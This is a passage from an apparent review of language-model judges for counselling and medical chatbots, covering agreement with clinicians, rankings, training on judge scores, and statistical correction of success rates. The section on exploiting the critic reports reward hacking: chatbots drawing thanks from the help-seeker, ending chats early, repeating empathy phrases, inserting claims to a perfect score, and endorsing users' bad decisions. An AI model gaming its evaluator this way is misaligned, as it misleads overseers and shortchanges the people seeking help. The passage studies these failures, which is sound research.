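A judge and a clinician can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In one example from DeLucia and colleagues, a pregnant woman asked a chatbot about lifting weights, and both the clinician and the judge found its answer incomplete. The clinician noted that it lacked a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen. The judge's verdict cited missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions that make lifting unsafe, such as pre-eclampsia.

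Across all the cases in which the judge and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, the judge identified the clinician's main concern in only 24.6%. Their reasons partly overlapped in another 45.2% and were entirely different in 30.2%. GPT-5 Mini made these comparisons using a few examples that the researchers had labelled, so the percentages depend on a language model's judgement.

The verdicts weren't very accurate either. Excluding one test with circular scoring, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.66 for every combination of judge and instructions. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers. The judges often objected to gaps that the clinicians considered unimportant. When a judge wrongly passed an answer, it had usually missed the clinician's concern.

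These were single answers to medical questions, judged by Llama 3.3 70B, a medical version of Llama and GPT-5 Mini. Stronger models might do better, but the same thing could happen in counselling. A clinician might say that a conversation helped because the person had made a realistic plan, while a language-model judge might give the same verdict because the last message was cheerful. The two would seem to agree perfectly until they judged a conversation that ended cheerfully without a plan.

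Belli and colleagues doubt that a critic's explanations for its verdicts can be trusted. Their yes-or-no questions record which failure led to each rating, so a clinician can check that failure against the transcript. The usual counselling critic returns only one of four sentences, so the clinician can check only the verdict.

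## Can the verdicts be used to rank or train counselling chatbots?

Language models and human judges have usually picked the same best chatbot when it was much better than its rivals, but not always when the chatbots were similar in quality. Training a chatbot on a language model's scores can produce improvements that clinicians recognise, but the chatbot may learn to get high scores instead of helping the person.

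### Rankings by critics and by people

The strongest agreement with human preferences comes from Yang and colleagues, whose chatbot learned from a critic's scores. It had the highest success rate of nine methods, and three annotators with backgrounds in psychology preferred it to each of the other eight. They chose it in 92% of comparisons with a plain prompt and 74% of comparisons with the runner-up, ICL-AIF, which uses feedback from practice conversations.

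The two rankings agree less below first place. We ranked the eight rivals by success rate with Qwen2.5 7B and by how often annotators preferred them to Yang's method, and the rank correlation was only about 0.4. PPDPP succeeded in 26.9% of conversations and a model fine-tuned on human chats in 8.5%, yet annotators preferred the fine-tuned model to Yang's method in 18% of comparisons and PPDPP in only 4%. The annotators seem to have compared single replies, whereas the critic read whole conversations, so they may have been judging different things.

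In the original PPDPP results, the critic and the annotators seem to agree more closely. By the critic's count, PPDPP succeeded in seven more conversations than ProCoT (which reasons about strategy before replying), six more than Ask-an-Expert and five more than ICL-AIF. Deng and colleagues report that annotators preferred PPDPP overall by 30% to 11% over ProCoT, 34% to 24% over Ask-an-Expert and 29% to 22% over ICL-AIF. PPDPP's leads fall in the same order on both measures, but this could easily be luck, because each of the critic's leads differs from the next by only one conversation.

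Deng's annotators did not compare the planner before and after reinforcement learning, so only the critic's verdicts support the rise in its success rate from 73.1% to 84.6%. Yang's comparison with a plain prompt is better evidence that training on verdicts can improve replies, though Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether real users' distress changed.

Zhu and colleagues found a disagreement at the top of the ranking. Their All-in-One model writes a message with one or more support strategies in a single step, while One-by-One adds the strategies one at a time. Three annotators ranked conversations from these two models and a single-strategy model on 50 test cases.

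| Supporter | Conversations the critic passed | Average human rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| One-by-One | 52 of 130 (40.0%) | 2.00 |
| All-in-One | 45 of 130 (34.6%) | 1.66 |
| Single strategy | 18 of 130 (13.8%) | 2.34 |
| GPT-5, untrained | 0 of 130 | not ranked |

The critic and the annotators both ranked the single-strategy model worst. They ranked the other two in opposite orders, but the critic's verdicts separated those two by only seven conversations. If we treat the two sets of conversations as independent, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, more than twice the gap. The human preference is somewhat stronger evidence, though it could also be partly chance. It came mostly from All-in-One's suggestions, which had an average rank of 1.62 against 1.98, while the two models were almost level on identifying the person's problem.

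More surprisingly, all three trained models beat GPT-5, though each has only 8 billion parameters. Nobody asked the annotators whether they agreed, so we can't tell from the human rankings whether GPT-5 was a poor supporter in this set-up or the critic undervalued it.

### When training on a judge works

Huang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a chatbot can learn useful skills from a language-model judge. They trained Qwen3-4B on ratings of nine therapy skills, with a penalty for unsafe behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's average skill rating rose from 0.16 to 0.59. The average rating from two clinicians, who didn't know which conversations came from the trained model, rose from 0.15 to 0.57.

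The judge was lenient about warmth, but this didn't inflate the improvement. Its rating for understanding rose by 0.34, and the clinicians' rose by 0.41. The judge was less reliable on safety. The average violation rate fell from 0.38 to 0.13 in its ratings, but only to 0.20 in the clinicians'. These differences are uncertain because there were only 20 conversations before training and 20 after.

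Huang and colleagues also checked whether the chatbot had merely learned to get high ratings from one particular judge model. Two other judge models still preferred the trained version, and so did an additional clinician. The gains also appeared with two patient simulators not used in training. Adding therapy jargon or making replies longer did not raise the judge's ratings.

These results don't transfer directly to a critic that judges whether the problem was solved. The judge in *TherapyGym* rates what the therapist does, such as asking for feedback or setting homework, so a patient's gratitude doesn't get the chatbot credit for homework it never set. The counselling critic rates the help-seeker's state, so gratitude may count directly toward a "solved" verdict.

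A larger study shows that a judge can be right about the overall effect of training but wrong about individual conversations. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to interview simulated patients and propose a diagnosis, with an automated grader supplying the reward. Psychiatrists then played 60 patients, each talking to both the trained and the untrained model, and other psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which model had conducted each interview.

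The psychiatrists scored the trained model higher in 46 of the 60 pairs, and the grader did so in 55. But they agreed on only 41 pairs (68%), slightly fewer than expected by chance, given how often both favoured the trained model (kappa = −0.14). The grader's scores therefore correctly showed that training had helped overall, but were nearly useless for identifying the cases in which it had.

Simulated patients made the improvement look bigger. With the same grader, the average gain was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 when psychiatrists played the patients, and 0.34 when a language model did. The gain with simulated patients was especially large for alliance and communication, which rose from 0.32 to 0.83. But of the 18 skills the independent psychiatrists rated, "fostering the relationship" was the only one without a statistically clear improvement. The psychiatrists who played patients did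 notice more empathy, so the gain in warmth was probably real but smaller than the scores with simulated patients implied.

Results from general medicine are similar. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), clinicians preferred a model trained on simulated patients to the original model in 87.6% of cases. As in psychiatric intake, the training rewards things a grader can look for in a transcript, such as whether the model asked about medication.

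### How a chatbot can exploit its critic

A critic can judge how the help-seeker feels only from what the help-seeker writes, and the supporter influences that. Suppose a chatbot ends every message with "Does that make you feel a little better?" A polite simulated help-seeker will often say yes, which gives the critic a direct statement of relief even if the chatbot has offered nothing useful. If such questions lead to higher scores, reinforcement learning makes them more common, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

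No published experiment seems to have shown that a chatbot trained on the "solved" verdict learned this trick, but similar things have happened with other rewards.

The closest example is *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which trained a chatbot to earn "love" reactions from real users. Users often gave these reactions at the end of a chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. In the most heavily trained version, the share of the chatbot's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes ended conversations unnecessarily. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A model that judges counselling conversations could encourage the same behaviour if it passes those that end with a warm goodbye.

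Models can exploit empathy scores too. *Doctor-R1* (2025) describes a medical model that, early in training, raised its empathy score by repeating empathetic statements while giving little information. The researchers noticed this because they read about 50 high-scoring conversations a day, and they call the instances minor. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *PEER* that reinforcement learning can amplify repetitive replies in emotional support, and they give redundant replies less weight in training.

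Sometimes a model's outputs include statements aimed at the judge. *OdysSim* (2026) trained a model on social role-play, and its outputs began to include claims that its relationship score should be perfect. A detector found such statements in roughly 20% to 25% of outputs, and a penalty reduced that to almost none. Outside dialogue, *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a model's outputs increasingly included claims to have met the grading criteria, even when the requested explanation was missing, and the judge could reward these claims. The equivalent in counselling would be a supporter telling the person that the problem is now solved.

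A stronger judge may be harder to fool. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), writing long replies and needlessly reaffirming earlier details raised scores from a judge with 3 billion parameters, but worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. However, the researchers hadn't trained the model that wrote the replies against Claude, so it had no opportunity to learn Claude's own weaknesses.

Training chatbots for emotional support has also produced generic comfort. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a chatbot with an emotion score that the simulated user updated after every reply. Models trained without a reasoning step tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you". The paper doesn't establish that the models were exploiting the score, since a model could simply write such phrases when it doesn't plan. The paper's best model, which reasoned first, improved from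 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100.

Harmful agreement is another plausible risk. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) used a simulated therapy app in which some users wanted the chatbot to approve of a bad decision, such as overspending. The training prompt asked a model to predict each user's rating, and those users rate approval above a sensible objection. Human raters may not catch this, because the lay raters in the study by Chi and colleagues often missed replies that endorsed the writer's view. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that adapting the reward to the conversation can make a chatbot more persuasive as well as more supportive.

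How much a chatbot can exploit its critic depends on what the training changes. PPDPP's planner only picks strategies, so it could overuse reassurance but couldn't write sentences tailored to the critic. Annotators liked its suggestions much better than Ask-an-Expert's but liked its comforting less, which doesn't suggest that it learned mainly to soothe.

Yang's method gives the chatbot more freedom because it trains the model that writes the replies. Like PPDPP's, its reward favours speed. The method simulates how a conversation might continue after each reply, then averages the critic's final score with 1 divided by the number of turns. A narrow pass of 0.6 after two turns gives (0.6 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.55, almost the same as a perfect score after eight turns, which gives (1 + 1/8) / 2 = 0.56. A chatbot could therefore be rewarded as much for quickly getting the person to express relief as for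 working through the problem.

Two features of Yang's experiment make it less likely that the chatbot simply learned to exploit the critic. The critic was Qwen2.5-72B in training and GPT-4o in testing, so tricks that worked only on Qwen would not have raised the final success rate. Using an untrained reward model also lowered the success rate from 26.5% to 18.5%, while the trained one raised it to 41.5%, so the gain depended on what the reward measured. But a trick that works on both critics, such as prompting the help-seeker to express hope, would still raise the success rate in testing.

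Zhu's models avoid the problem in a different way. Their reinforcement learning rewarded them for choosing the same strategies as the human supporters in ESConv and did not use the critic's verdict. One-by-One still went from 34 successes to 52. The critic's standards could have influenced the models indirectly, because GPT-5 was one of four models that supplied examples of reasoning.

### One model in several roles

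In Deng's main experiments, ChatGPT played the supporter, the help-seeker and the critic. Using one model for all three roles can introduce several biases. The critic may favour a supporter whose writing resembles its own, and the help-seeker may respond well to advice that the same model would have given. When the same model writes and interprets the help-seeker's expressions of relief, it may also treat a phrase as strong evidence of recovery when a person would find it merely polite.

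Most research covers only self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own writing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight models on medical conversations of two, four, six and eight turns. At every length, each model on average ranked its own conversations higher than outside judges did. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found the same pattern for all four judges of customer complaints, though it was much weaker for GPT-5 than for the others.

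In one exception, GPT-5 Nano rated its own therapeutic dialogues lower than GLM-5 rated them on five of six qualities (*StoryMI*, 2026).

GPT-5 could have favoured itself in Zhu's tests even though it passed none of its own conversations. Self-preference means rating one's own work higher than others would, so a biased judge can still give bad work a bad rating. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, one model chose its own conversations in anywhere from 72.6% to 29.9% of comparisons as their quality changed, and at 29.9% it still ranked them higher than outside judges did. Checking GPT-5 for this bias would require scoring the same conversations with other critics.

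Replacing only the critic does not remove the help-seeker's influence, because the transcript already contains the help-seeker's reactions. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents, therefore replaced both the simulated user and the judge and reran every conversation. Each row in the table shows the scores when one model played both roles.

| User and judge | Score of Claude Opus 4.6 | Score of Gemini 3.1 Pro | Score of GPT-5.4 |
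|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 65.8% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2% | 57.9% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 34.2% | 47.4% |

Claude came first each time, but GPT-5.4 moved from third place to second when it also played the user and judge. The scores are consistent with a test of 38 tasks, so GPT-5.4 first trailed Gemini by two tasks and later led it by five. The change could be due to self-preference or to a simulated user that was harder for Gemini to deal with. Every model also scored lower when Claude no longer played the user and judge, which is another reason not to compare success rates from different set-ups.

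Even researchers who recognise the problem don't always keep the roles apart. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) requires the simulated user, the judge and the chatbot to come from different model families, but its experiments used Gemini 3.1 Pro as both the user and the main judge, and Gemini models were among the chatbots tested. The paper checks the results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a replacement judge, although DeepSeek models were also among the chatbots.

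In RLVER, the simulated help-seeker also provides the score. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the default simulated user in both training and testing. They argue that deriving the score step by step from the user's personality and goals makes it verifiable and helps prevent reward hacking. The steps make the score easier to inspect, but a consistent score can still be wrong about how a person would feel.

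### Correcting the success rate

If people label a sample of the conversations, researchers can estimate the critic's errors and correct the success rate. They need two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of true successes that the critic passes, and specificity is the share of true failures that it fails. The correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, is:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

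Suppose a critic passes 77% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. The corrected success rate is (0.77 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.37 / 0.55, or 67%. In 100 conversations, about 67 would be true successes, and the critic would pass 64 of them. It would also wrongly pass 13 of the 33 failures, for a total of 77.

The formula dates from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. The paper adds confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty in the human-labelled sample. This uncertainty matters for counselling critics because specificity is estimated from labelled failures, which may be rare. If the specificity of 0.60 came from 20 labelled failures, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.78. The corrected rate would then range from 47% to 75%, even if the sensitivity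 were known exactly.

With fewer failures, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one dataset from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

A more serious problem arises when researchers use one set of error rates for two chatbots. Suppose chatbots A and B both truly succeed in 67% of conversations, and the critic's sensitivity is 0.95 for both. The critic recognises 60% of A's failures but only 40% of B's, because B has learned to draw thanks from the help-seeker. It therefore passes 77% of A's conversations and 83% of B's. If the researchers correct both rates with the specificity measured on A, they get 67% for A and 79% for B, which widens B's false lead from about 7 points to 12.

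This happens because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for one no better than chance. In the example it is 0.55, so the correction nearly doubles any false gap.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the problem occurs with real data. Fiedler compared two models on exam questions and found that a judge's J can differ greatly between them. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 when judging Gemma 3 and 0.38 when judging Qwen2.5. In one comparison that used shared error rates, the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them before trusting a correction.

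The same reasoning can be used to estimate how much exploitation would be needed to explain PPDPP's improvement. If the critic had the invented error rates from the first example, the success rate of 73.1% before reinforcement learning would correspond to a true rate of 60%. If the true rate then stayed at 60% while the observed rate rose to 84.6%, the share of failures the critic passed would have to rise from 40% to 69%. That is a large change, but it can't be ruled out because nobody has labelled the conversations.

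Researchers can avoid assuming that the critic has the same error rates for every chatbot by having people label a sample of each chatbot's conversations. One such method, PPI++, starts with the success rate in the human labels. It then adjusts that rate using the difference between the critic's pass rates in the full test and in the sample, giving the critic less weight when it is less informative. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ remained fairly stable when the critic was poor or its errors differed between models. It costs more because each new chatbot needs its own labels.

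No formula can usefully correct GPT-5's success rate of zero. The corrected rate is also zero if the critic never passes a failure, and negative if it sometimes does. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges that look for faults in transaction agents, points out that a judge's rate of zero can't limit the true rate without independent human data. With no passes in 130 conversations, the long-run pass rate is probably below about 2.3%. If the critic recognises 95% of successes, the true success rate is almost certainly very low too. But if it recognises only one success in 20, GPT-5 could have solved the problem in as many as 46% of its conversations.
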